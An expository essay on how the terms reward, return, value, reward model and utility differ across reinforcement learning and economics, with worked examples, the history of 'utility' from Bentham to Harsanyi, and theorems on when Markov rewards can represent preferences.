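# How loose use of "reward", "value" and "utility" misleads arguments about AI alignment

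## What do reward, return, value, reward model and utility mean?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, some procedure scores what it did with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it on board games, robots and data-centre cooling, and developers use it in the later stages of training language models such as ChatGPT. People writing about these systems often say that "the AI maximises reward", which can mean three different things. It can describe the training algorithm, in which case it is close to true by construction, because the algorithm is designed to raise the expected total of rewards. It can be a claim about what guides the trained system's choices, which only evidence about that system can support. It can also express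 the designer's hope that a high total will mean a job well done, though the designer may have picked the rewards badly. An argument that starts with the first meaning and ends with the second has switched from the algorithm to the trained system, even if the wording stays the same.

The meanings of "return", "value" and "utility" can shift in the same way, partly because the terms come from different fields. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces "reward" to the study of animal behaviour and the mathematics of value to control engineering, whereas "utility" comes from economics and decision theory. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, borrows terms from all these fields.

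### States, policies and rewards

Formally, the system acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it is in a state $s$, which holds the information it has about its situation, and takes an action $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. Its state is the room temperature, its actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and its reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 at other steps. Training might produce a policy that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

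Reward is a single number $r_t$ for a single step $t$, and the reward function is the rule or code that computes it. Whether that computation counts as part of the agent is partly a matter of convention. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's widely used textbook places it outside the agent, even when the hardware sits inside the robot. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that this is because the computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know exactly how its rewards arise, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. This convention for stating problems does not guarantee that a physical machine cannot reach its own reward circuitry.

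The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 later rewards count as much as immediate ones. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the system reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read $\gamma$ as an assumption that the run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at the next step.

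Return is a fact about one run. Value is an average over the runs that might follow, and it comes in two versions, one for states and one for actions:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the system follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The superscript is easy to overlook, but a state has a value only relative to a policy. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with golf, where each stroke gives a reward of −1. A player who only ever putts needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has value −6 under that policy. It has a higher value if the player also uses a driver.

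A state's value can also differ from the immediate reward it gives. In a small grid world from the same chapter, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that moves at random, every action from one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the move lands the system near an edge, where it is likely to bump into the boundary and lose points. Another square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it leads to a square with positive value.

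The last quantity compares an action with the policy's own average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy in the same state. For most policies, some actions have a positive advantage, so the policy could do better. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the highest advantage in every state under an optimal policy is zero by definition, so every action's advantage is zero or negative.

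### A problem with two states

To illustrate the differences with numbers, suppose a system starts in state A, where it can leave or move. Leaving gives a reward of 0 and ends the run. Moving gives a reward of −1 and leads to state B, where the only available action gives a reward of +10 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

The return from A is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$ for moving and 0 for leaving, so the best policy moves. The value of A under that policy is 8, and the value of B is 10 even though the reward for entering B is $-1$. The second and last columns below show the advantage under the best policy and under a policy that chooses between moving and leaving at A by a fair coin toss, which gives A a value of only 4.

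| Action at A | Advantage, best policy | Immediate reward | Action value | Advantage, coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | −8 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Move | 0 | −1 | 8 | +4 |

A system that chose by immediate reward would leave, since 0 is greater than −1, and would forgo a return of 8. Sutton and Barto state the general rule in their opening chapter, *Introduction*: "We seek actions that bring about states of highest value, not highest reward". The better choice also depends on the discount factor. Moving is worth $-1 + 10\gamma$, so leaving is better for any $\gamma$ below 0.1, even though the rewards are the same.

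Moving has a reward of −1, a value of 8, and an advantage of 0 or +4 depending on the policy. All of these numbers are correct, so describing one as "how good the action is" is ambiguous unless the writer also says which quantity it is.

### The algorithm, the policy and the designer

The same example shows what a training algorithm does with reward. Let the policy start as the coin toss, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A common kind of algorithm, the policy gradient, changes them according to

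$$\Delta\theta \propto A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the sampled action more probable, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the change. The advantage is +4 when the policy moves, so moving becomes more likely, and −4 when it leaves, so leaving becomes less likely. After enough rounds, the policy is "at A, move". The numbers −1, 10 and 8 shaped this rule but don't appear in it, just as the thermostat's rule includes a temperature but no reward.

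Murphy's notation separates the policy from the learning algorithm. The policy is a function from the system's internal state to an action. The learning algorithm takes in observations, actions and rewards and returns new parameters, typically on a slower timescale. Reward is therefore an input to the learning algorithm but, in the simplest case, not to the policy. In a slot-machine problem, however, where the system has to find out which arm pays best, Murphy builds the state from past rewards, so they do reach the policy. Some systems also choose each action by comparing estimated action values at that moment, so a forecast of reward directly guides the choice before the reward itself arrives.

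The textbook term "agent" blurs this distinction because Sutton and Barto define it as the learner and decision maker together. On that definition, their remark that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward" is a fair summary of training. Once developers stop training and release the system, only the decision maker, the trained policy, remains. We can't infer from the definition of reinforcement learning what that policy pursues, if it pursues anything. Sutton and Barto warn in the textbook's *Introduction* that failing to separate the problem from the methods for solving it causes many confusions.

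A reward function can be described without anyone pursuing reward. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls the picture of an agent pursuing reward the algorithm's perspective. Knox also presents a second perspective, in which a reward function, given a discount factor and a distribution of starting states, ranks all possible policies by their expected returns. That ranking exists whether or not anyone trains a policy.

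Whether a reward function achieves what its designer wants also depends on this ordering. Sutton and Barto tell designers to choose rewards so that maximising them achieves what the designers want, and warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Knox gives an example from autonomous driving. A car earns +1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 when it then crashes, a total of 3. A car that stays parked earns 0. The sign of each reward looks reasonable, but the totals rank the crash above staying parked. Of nine published reward functions that Knox and coauthors could check in this way, seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above not driving at all. An algorithm that maximised such a reward perfectly would be working correctly, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the reward function.

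### Reward models and utility functions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs one number, which developers use as the reward in training. They usually fit the model to people's comparisons between answers. Lambert contrasts a reward model with the reward function of classical reinforcement learning, which is a fixed part of the environment. Knox says that the "reward function" in training from human feedback is not a reward function in the usual sense.

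In standard chatbot training, a whole answer counts as one action, the run ends there, and $\gamma$ is 1, so reward and return are the same number. This encourages people to use the words interchangeably, which is harmless in that case but becomes risky once a task has several scored steps, as a long conversation may. Some training algorithms also run a value network beside the reward model, and the two can look alike because each is a language model with an extra layer that outputs numbers. In Lambert's summary, the reward model scores how good the whole answer is, while the value function estimates how much reward remains from the current point.

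A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In expected utility theory, we also rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' numbers. Under this definition, the person or machine with the preferences doesn't have to compute the numbers or feel anything. Economists have sometimes used "utility" in a different sense, to mean wellbeing.

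Knox's slides include a table of equivalent terms across fields, which matches utility with return. It also matches return with "fitness" in evolutionary algorithms and, with the sign reversed, "cost" in control theory. It lists no utility-theory equivalent for reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) explains why return corresponds to utility. A reward function and a discount factor together rank whole runs by their returns, and rank gambles over runs by their expected returns. Suppose that in a driving task a successful trip has return 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has expected return $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked. Many people would rather stay parked. For them, these returns rank the three certain outcomes correctly but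 are not a utility function, because they rank the gamble wrongly.

A single reward cannot serve as the utility. In the two-state example, the first reward ranks leaving above moving, but the return ranks the complete runs in the opposite order. Murphy describes choosing a policy by its expected sum of rewards as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. This is right as long as the utility is the sum of rewards, not an individual reward.

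### The terms side by side

| Term | Attached to | Who or what computes it | Does it reach the policy when it acts? | Field that uses the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One step | A reward function that designers write, or a reward model | Normally not; it goes to the training algorithm. Yes, if the state records past rewards | Reinforcement learning; control theory has "cost" |
| Return | One run | The training algorithm, by adding up rewards | No, the run is not over yet | Reinforcement learning |
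| State value | A state, given a policy | Exact calculation in small problems, a learned estimate in large ones | In systems that use it to look ahead; not in the usual training of chatbots | Reinforcement learning and control theory |
| Action value | An action in a state, given a policy | As for state value | Yes, where the policy picks the action with the highest one | Reinforcement learning |
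| Advantage | An action in a state, against the policy's average | Usually the training algorithm, from values and returns | Rarely; a policy can also pick the action with the highest advantage | Reinforcement learning |
| Reward model's score | A finished output | A neural network separate from the policy | No | Language-model training |
| Utility | An outcome, or a gamble over outcomes | An analyst, from observed preferences, or a designer | It need not; people can have a utility function without consulting it | Economics and decision theory |

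Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that in control theory "value function" means the value under the best possible policy, while in reinforcement learning every policy has a value function. The same paper gives "return-to-go" as another name for the value function, but Murphy uses the similar term "reward-to-go" for the return. Lambert defines the terms clearly but writes in one place that the agent receives "a fixed numerical return" for a given state and action, which is a reward under those definitions. A reader who has the formulas can quickly work out what is meant in each case.

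## What happened in economics when one word, utility, had several meanings?

Confusing "return" with "reward" does little harm when the formulas show which is meant. Economists had more trouble with "utility". The philosopher John Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that many of them came to accept a doubtful claim about risk and wellbeing, most likely because they used the word for two different things.

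### From usefulness to a number

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed this to one kind of usefulness, an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness or to prevent their opposites. In this sense, a coat has utility because it keeps its wearer warm. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). After Jevons, as Broome recounts in *‘Utility’* (1999), economists began to use the word for the good an object produces rather than its tendency to produce that good, so a person's utility came to mean that person's own good, or wellbeing.

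Economists next began to use a utility function merely to represent preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi credits this change to Vilfredo Pareto and especially to John Hicks, whose book appeared in 1939. Economists liked the new usage partly because it freed them from an outdated psychology of pleasure-seeking, and partly because they could observe choices but not happiness. Harsanyi adds that they could have restated the whole theory in terms of preferences without mentioning utility, though this would have been somewhat less convenient.

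Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, complained that the old word "utility" made readers think of satisfaction, when its new meaning was only how strongly someone wants a thing (quoted in Benicourt, 2008, *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*). He preferred "desiredness", which readers would not mistake for an ethical term, but most economists kept "utility".

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave "utility" its stricter meaning, in which a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. They showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms has such a utility function.

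The last two meanings differ in how freely we may change the numbers. Suppose someone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, and we write this as 10, 6 and 0. If we care only about the order, we can square the numbers to get 100, 36 and 0, or apply any other increasing transformation. Gambles are more demanding. On the original numbers, an even chance of $x$ or $z$ has an expected utility of 5, so the person prefers $y$ for certain. On the squared numbers the gamble scores 50 and $y$ only 36, which gets the preference wrong. The only changes that preserve the expected-utility ranking of every possible gamble are the positive affine ones:

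$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Doubling the numbers and adding 3, for instance, gives 23, 15 and 3. The gamble now scores 13, still below 15. The zero and the unit have changed, but the step from $z$ to $y$ is still one and a half times the step from $y$ to $x$. Economists call a scale with this property cardinal. The word makes it easy to think that the scale measures an amount of something, most obviously wellbeing.

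### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Broome's diagnosis starts from a harmless fact about the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. If a person's utilities for three outcomes are 2, 1 and 0, the person must be indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, because both options have an expected utility of 1. Everyone the theory covers is neutral about risk to utility in this way, because we choose the numbers to make it so, and therefore we can't infer anything about a person's character from it.

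If "utility" also means wellbeing, the same sentence seems to mean that one unit of wellbeing for certain is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. Broome calls this substantive claim Bernoulli's hypothesis. The definition doesn't support it, and Broome finds it implausible. If the goodness of someone's day depended on how many hours they spent thinking about philosophy, an hour for certain could well be better than a coin toss between two hours and none.

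To see how the two kinds of neutrality come apart, suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, $u = \sqrt{w}$.

| Option | Expected wellbeing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of wellbeing for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Even chance of 2 units or none | 1 | 0.71 |
| Even chance of 4 units or none | 2 | 1 |

This person prefers one unit of wellbeing for certain to an even chance of two units or none, and would give up that gamble for any certain amount above half a unit. The prize would have to be four units, which have a utility of 2, for the gamble to be as attractive as the certain unit. So the person is neutral about risk to utility, like everyone else, but strongly averse to risk to wellbeing.

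We cannot tell from choices alone whether a real person is like this. Suppose someone prefers \$100 for certain to an even chance of \$200 or nothing. The second \$100 might add less to their wellbeing than the first, or each \$100 might add the same amount and they might avoid the gamble because of the risk itself. A utility function equal to the square root of money fits both explanations.

Daniel Bernoulli relied on the first kind of explanation in 1738 to analyse the St Petersburg paradox, a game with an infinite expected payout that few people would pay much to play. He wrote in Latin, and a translation published in 1954 rendered his word *emolumentum* as "utility". The hypothesis is therefore older than the confusion over the English word, and someone could hold it without being confused. Broome reports that the hypothesis was unattractive enough to bring expected utility theory into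 disrepute in the early twentieth century. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then rebuilt the theory without relying on the hypothesis, but they didn't make that clear.

### Arrow's warning and Harsanyi's two arguments

By 1951, Kenneth Arrow had seen that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale does not measure welfare. In a passage that Broome quotes, Arrow observes that we could square the numbers on the scale and say that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers. Outcomes scored 10, 6 and 0 would become 100, 36 and 0, and taking square roots before averaging would predict the same choices. The original scale is the most convenient one for describing behaviour under risk, but in Arrow's words "it has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Using it to divide up society's income would make people's shares depend on their taste for gambling.

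Harsanyi took the opposite view in 1975, saying that the main task of von Neumann and Morgenstern's function is to show how much subjective importance a person gives to various goals, and that attitudes to risk are secondary. His argument, again as quoted by Broome, was that "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Broome answers that the name doesn't show this, because "utility" would suggest usefulness in English, and in economics it officially means only that the numbers represent preferences. Harsanyi's argument relied on the name, so he could not have made it if von Neumann and Morgenstern had called their function an index of choice under risk.

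The answer mattered a great deal because of a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. In Broome's version, the theorem assumes that what is good for each person and what is good overall both obey the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. It follows that overall goodness is the sum of individual utilities, with the units suitably chosen. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that overall goodness is the sum of people's wellbeing.

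The proof works only if utility measures wellbeing. Two people with one unit of wellbeing each have less in total than a pair in which one person has three units and the other has none (2 against 3). But if each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, the first pair has more total utility (2 against about 1.73). The theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

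Broome thinks Harsanyi had a better argument available. Calling one difference in wellbeing larger than another plausibly means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. In the earlier example the person prefers $y$ to an even chance of $x$ or $z$, so the possible loss from $y$ to $z$ outweighs the possible gain from $y$ to $x$. The utilities match this, with a loss of 6 against a gain of 4. This comparison alone is weak evidence that utilities measure wellbeing, since the gamble may be worse merely because it is risky. The theorem strengthens the argument, because the same utility differences also determine how one person's gain weighs against another person's loss. If the same numbers give the right weights in both cases, it becomes more plausible that they measure amounts of wellbeing. Prioritarians can still reject the conclusion, but then they need to explain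 how else to measure wellbeing.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi never connected von Neumann-Morgenstern utility to wellbeing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that one proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that it gives a compelling reason to treat utility as a cardinal measure of wellbeing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is more sympathetic to Harsanyi. On this account, "wellbeing" was vague before the 1940s. People could often say which of two lives went better, but their usage didn't settle which cardinal scale they meant. Harsanyi could therefore choose the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, and the critics were mostly arguing about semantics.

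Greaves may well be right about the history, but if we measure wellbeing by von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, neutrality about risk to wellbeing is true by definition, so we can't present it as a finding about people. Anyone who has been using a different scale, such as hours of philosophy, has to convert it to von Neumann-Morgenstern utility before applying the theorem, which Harsanyi didn't do when he argued from the name "utility".

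Broome proposed that economists and philosophers stop using "utility" for wellbeing. His essay *Utility* (1991) drew a reply from Sen, *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (1991), which Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Elsewhere, in passages that Benicourt quotes, Sen says that "utility" means pleasure or happiness for classical utilitarians, and the fulfilment of desires or a representation of choices for modern ones. Benicourt objects that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all meant happiness, and that Sen has confused the economists' descriptive term with the philosophers' ethical standard. Sen counts both Sidgwick and Harsanyi as modern. The objection is fair about Sidgwick but less persuasive about Harsanyi, who did define utility by preferences.

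### Decision utility and experienced utility

In the square-root example, an outcome with more utility always had more wellbeing too, and only the sizes of the differences were in doubt. Psychologists have found cases in which ranking outcomes by utility doesn't even put them in order of wellbeing. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster to use, so the two have equal decision utility despite their very different experienced utility.

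People with normal memories make a similar mistake. In a study at a Toronto hospital, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. Their overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although some procedures lasted far longer than others. A second study randomly assigned half of 682 patients to a procedure about a minute longer than necessary. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and this group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant.

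Suppose, for example, that a procedure ends at its worst pain, rated 8. The average of peak and end is then 8. Another minute at 4 lowers that average to 6, even though the patient suffers more in total. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better, so they may choose the one with more pain. An economist who inferred wellbeing from those choices would rank the two procedures in the wrong order.

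Experienced utility also has a different scale. Kahneman and colleagues argue that it has a natural zero, where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Adding a constant to every number would move that zero and lose information, whereas adding a constant to a von Neumann-Morgenstern function doesn't change the preferences it represents.

The distinction matters in practice because health economists value illnesses and treatments by asking people what they would prefer. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that such preferences are unlikely to yield meaningful data about what it is like to live in different states of health. But Kahneman and colleagues say they apply experienced utility only where a separate value judgment makes experience the right standard. Harsanyi rejects it as a general standard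 of wellbeing, because people want real success and affection and would not settle for an illusion that felt the same.

### Causes and objects of preference

One more mistake arises even when everyone agrees that a utility function only represents preferences. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, imagines a person who cares about comfort $c$ and excitement $e$, and who gives comfort more weight with age $t$:

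$$U(c, e; t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

Suppose that $\log c$ is 3 and $\log e$ is 1. At age 40 the formula gives 1.8, and at age 60 it gives 2.2. It would be easy to conclude that this person likes getting older. But we can divide the formula by $t/100$ to get

$$V(c, e; t) = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t} - 1\right)\log e$$

At any given age, $V$ ranks every combination of comfort and excitement as $U$ does, so it represents the same preferences. Yet $V$ falls from 4.5 to about 3.7 between ages 40 and 60. We can't infer from either function's change whether the person wants to be older, because neither function represents any preference about age. Age helps cause the person's preferences, which are about comfort and excitement.

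Something that shapes a person's preferences can also be something the person has preferences about. Someone whose tastes change with age may also dread getting older, but we need separate evidence of the dread. The same is true of reward in AI training. Reward helps to cause whatever preferences the trained policy has, if it has any, but that doesn't tell us whether reward is one of the things the policy prefers.

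Broome takes his examples from published economics, including Menahem Yaari's model of addiction, in which drinking whisky in the past makes whisky more attractive now. In Broome's simplified version, a person's utility on the second day is $w_1 w_2 + b_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the whisky drunk on each day and $b_2$ is the second day's bread. Yaari assumed that raising any of these utilities is good for the person, other things being equal, which would make the first day's drinking a benefit on the second day. But dividing by $w_1$ gives $w_2 + b_2/w_1$, which represents the same second-day preferences and falls as $w_1$ rises. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

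Harsanyi made a more ambitious attempt to treat the causes of preferences as objects of preference. To compare two people's wellbeing, Harsanyi proposed asking which life we would prefer, counting each person's attitudes as part of that life. Serge-Christophe Kolm put the idea most clearly: if something makes two people's preferences differ, adding it to the things they are choosing between will make their preferences identical. Broome replies with a personal example. Being an academic has led Broome to value knowledge, and so to prefer an academic's life to a financial adviser's, even one that includes the adviser's tastes. The adviser may rank the same two lives the other way. Including the cause in the description of each life doesn't stop it from affecting the preferences of the person comparing them.

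Harsanyi advises people making such comparisons to set aside their own attitudes as far as they can, as a historian tries to set aside political prejudice. That may reduce bias, but Broome doubts that bias is the whole problem. Two well-informed, rational people can give different weight to knowledge and to luxury, and then there is no shared ranking of the two lives for them to discover.

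## When can a reward function stand in for a utility function?

Economists start from a person's preferences and look for numbers that represent them. Designers of reinforcement learning systems write the numbers first, as rewards, and hope that the returns rank runs the way they want. This can only work if suitable rewards exist, and Richard Sutton conjectured that they always do. His reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

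In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. The earlier reward hypothesis has a similar name but is about which goals we can write as rewards, and either claim could be true without the other. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to the 2021 thesis, arguing among other things that a single-number reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

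### From preferences to rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences rewards can represent. They consider preferences among gambles whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
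- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a 30% chance of an apple to a 30% chance of a banana, if the other 70% is chocolate in both cases.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history. A designer could turn it into rewards by setting each step's reward equal to the change in utility that step brings. But computing that change may require remembering the whole history so far, and reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

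For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write $t$ for a single step (here not a time) and $t \cdot h$ for the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. Take any two continuations A and B. Putting the same step in front of both has to shrink the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, or leave it unchanged:

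$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. Suppose the step is an hour of paperwork, the continuations are a concert and a walk, and $\gamma$ is 1. In the first gamble, a fair coin gives either paperwork followed by the concert, or just the walk. In the second, it gives either paperwork followed by the walk, or just the concert. The axiom requires indifference because both gambles offer the same chances of paperwork, concert and walk, and differ only in whether the paperwork delays the concert or the walk.

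The reward formula follows in one move. Let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then $u(t \cdot B)$ is the utility of the step on its own, which we can call its reward $r(t)$, and the equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the earlier formula for the return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. By the Markov Reward Theorem, a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward and discount of this form represent it. Bowling and colleagues provide a version in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

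Because the theorem holds in both directions, a designer who writes a Markov reward function and maximises its expected return has accepted all five axioms, knowingly or not. When those axioms hold, the return can serve as the utility of a history.

The preferences may belong to the agent or to its designer. Bowling and colleagues cover the designer's preferences by defining them over what the designer observes. A suitable reward function then represents the designer's goal.

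### Visiting exactly one room

It is easy to find a sensible goal that breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose someone wants to visit exactly one of two rooms, L and R. Visiting neither room has utility 0, visiting both also has utility 0, and visiting either one alone has utility 1. If we rank gambles by expected utility, the first four axioms hold. Since the empty history has utility 0, the reward for entering each room must equal the utility of visiting it alone, which is 1. For visiting L and then R, the formula gives

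$$u(L \cdot R) = r(L) + \gamma(L)\,u(R) = 1 + \gamma(L) \geq 1$$

The person wanted this to be 0. The discount factor can't be negative, so no Markov reward on these steps represents the preference.

The difficulty arises because the past changes which future is better. At the start, entering R is better than stopping, but after a visit to L, stopping is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call preferences memoryless if a shared past never changes the comparison between two futures. They show that memoryless preferences that satisfy the four original axioms can be represented by a reward at each step and a multiplier on everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom amounts to memorylessness with the multiplier capped at 1.

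A designer can often solve the problem by recording the past in the state. If the state includes whether the person has already visited the other room, the first room visited can earn +1 and the second −1, so visiting both adds up to 0 with no discounting. Whether a Markov reward can express a goal therefore depends on both the goal and how the designer defines the state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes similar failures when a goal is given as a set of acceptable policies. In one case, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If the actions don't affect where the agent goes next, each policy's value is a contribution from the first state plus one from the second. The two acceptable policies together contain the same four contributions as the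 two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total value, and no reward function can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. There is also no suitable reward function for "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

In another of their cases, which is less worrying, a designer might accept one policy and reject another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but they produce the same behaviour, so Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption.

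To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. People don't pick their goals at random, so we can't infer from this what share of practical goals would fail. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. But even if a goal has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single one that works in all of them, which matters to anyone who trains a system in one environment and uses it in another.

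### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Stuart Armstrong reached a more favourable result in *Utility versus Reward function* by letting rewards depend on the whole history so far. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, every reward function then has an equivalent utility function and vice versa. To turn rewards into utility, we add up the rewards in each complete history. To turn utility into rewards, we fix a reference policy and set the reward at each step to the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows that policy from then on. The intermediate expectations cancel, so the rewards add up to the final utility, apart from a constant.

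The equivalence is only partial when the run may never end. Every bounded, discounted reward function still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but Armstrong gives an example where the reverse construction fails. An agent can choose action $a$ or $b$ at each step. Its utility is 1 if it chooses $a$ forever and 0 if it ever chooses $b$. If the reference policy always chooses $b$, the expected utility under that policy is 0 whatever the agent has done so far, so every reward is 0 and the rewards give no reason to prefer $a$.

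The construction works for this example if the reference policy always chooses $a$. It then gives a reward of 1 at the start and cancels it with a penalty at the first $b$, which matches the utility function (although with discounting the penalty has to grow without limit the later $b$ comes). But other utility functions have no matching rewards. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses $b$ infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If some rewards added up to these utilities, the running total would be near 1 after enough choices of $b$ in a row, and near 0 after enough choices of $a$ in a row. An agent that kept alternating between long enough runs of $b$ and $a$ would choose $b$ infinitely often, so its utility would be 1, but its running total would never settle. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore right, even though the example doesn't fully establish it.

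The proofs also assume an agent that calculates every expectation exactly. For ordinary systems, Armstrong suggests that utility functions are more useful when designers know which outcomes they want, and reward functions when they know which local moves are good.

### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

Even when a suitable reward function exists, it isn't the only one. Designers use this freedom to add rewards that speed up learning, but some additions change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning system for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The system rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

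Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards safely. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, so an agent gets no extra reward for riding in circles. With discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states still cancel along a run. If the final state has potential 0, the extra rewards change the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best.

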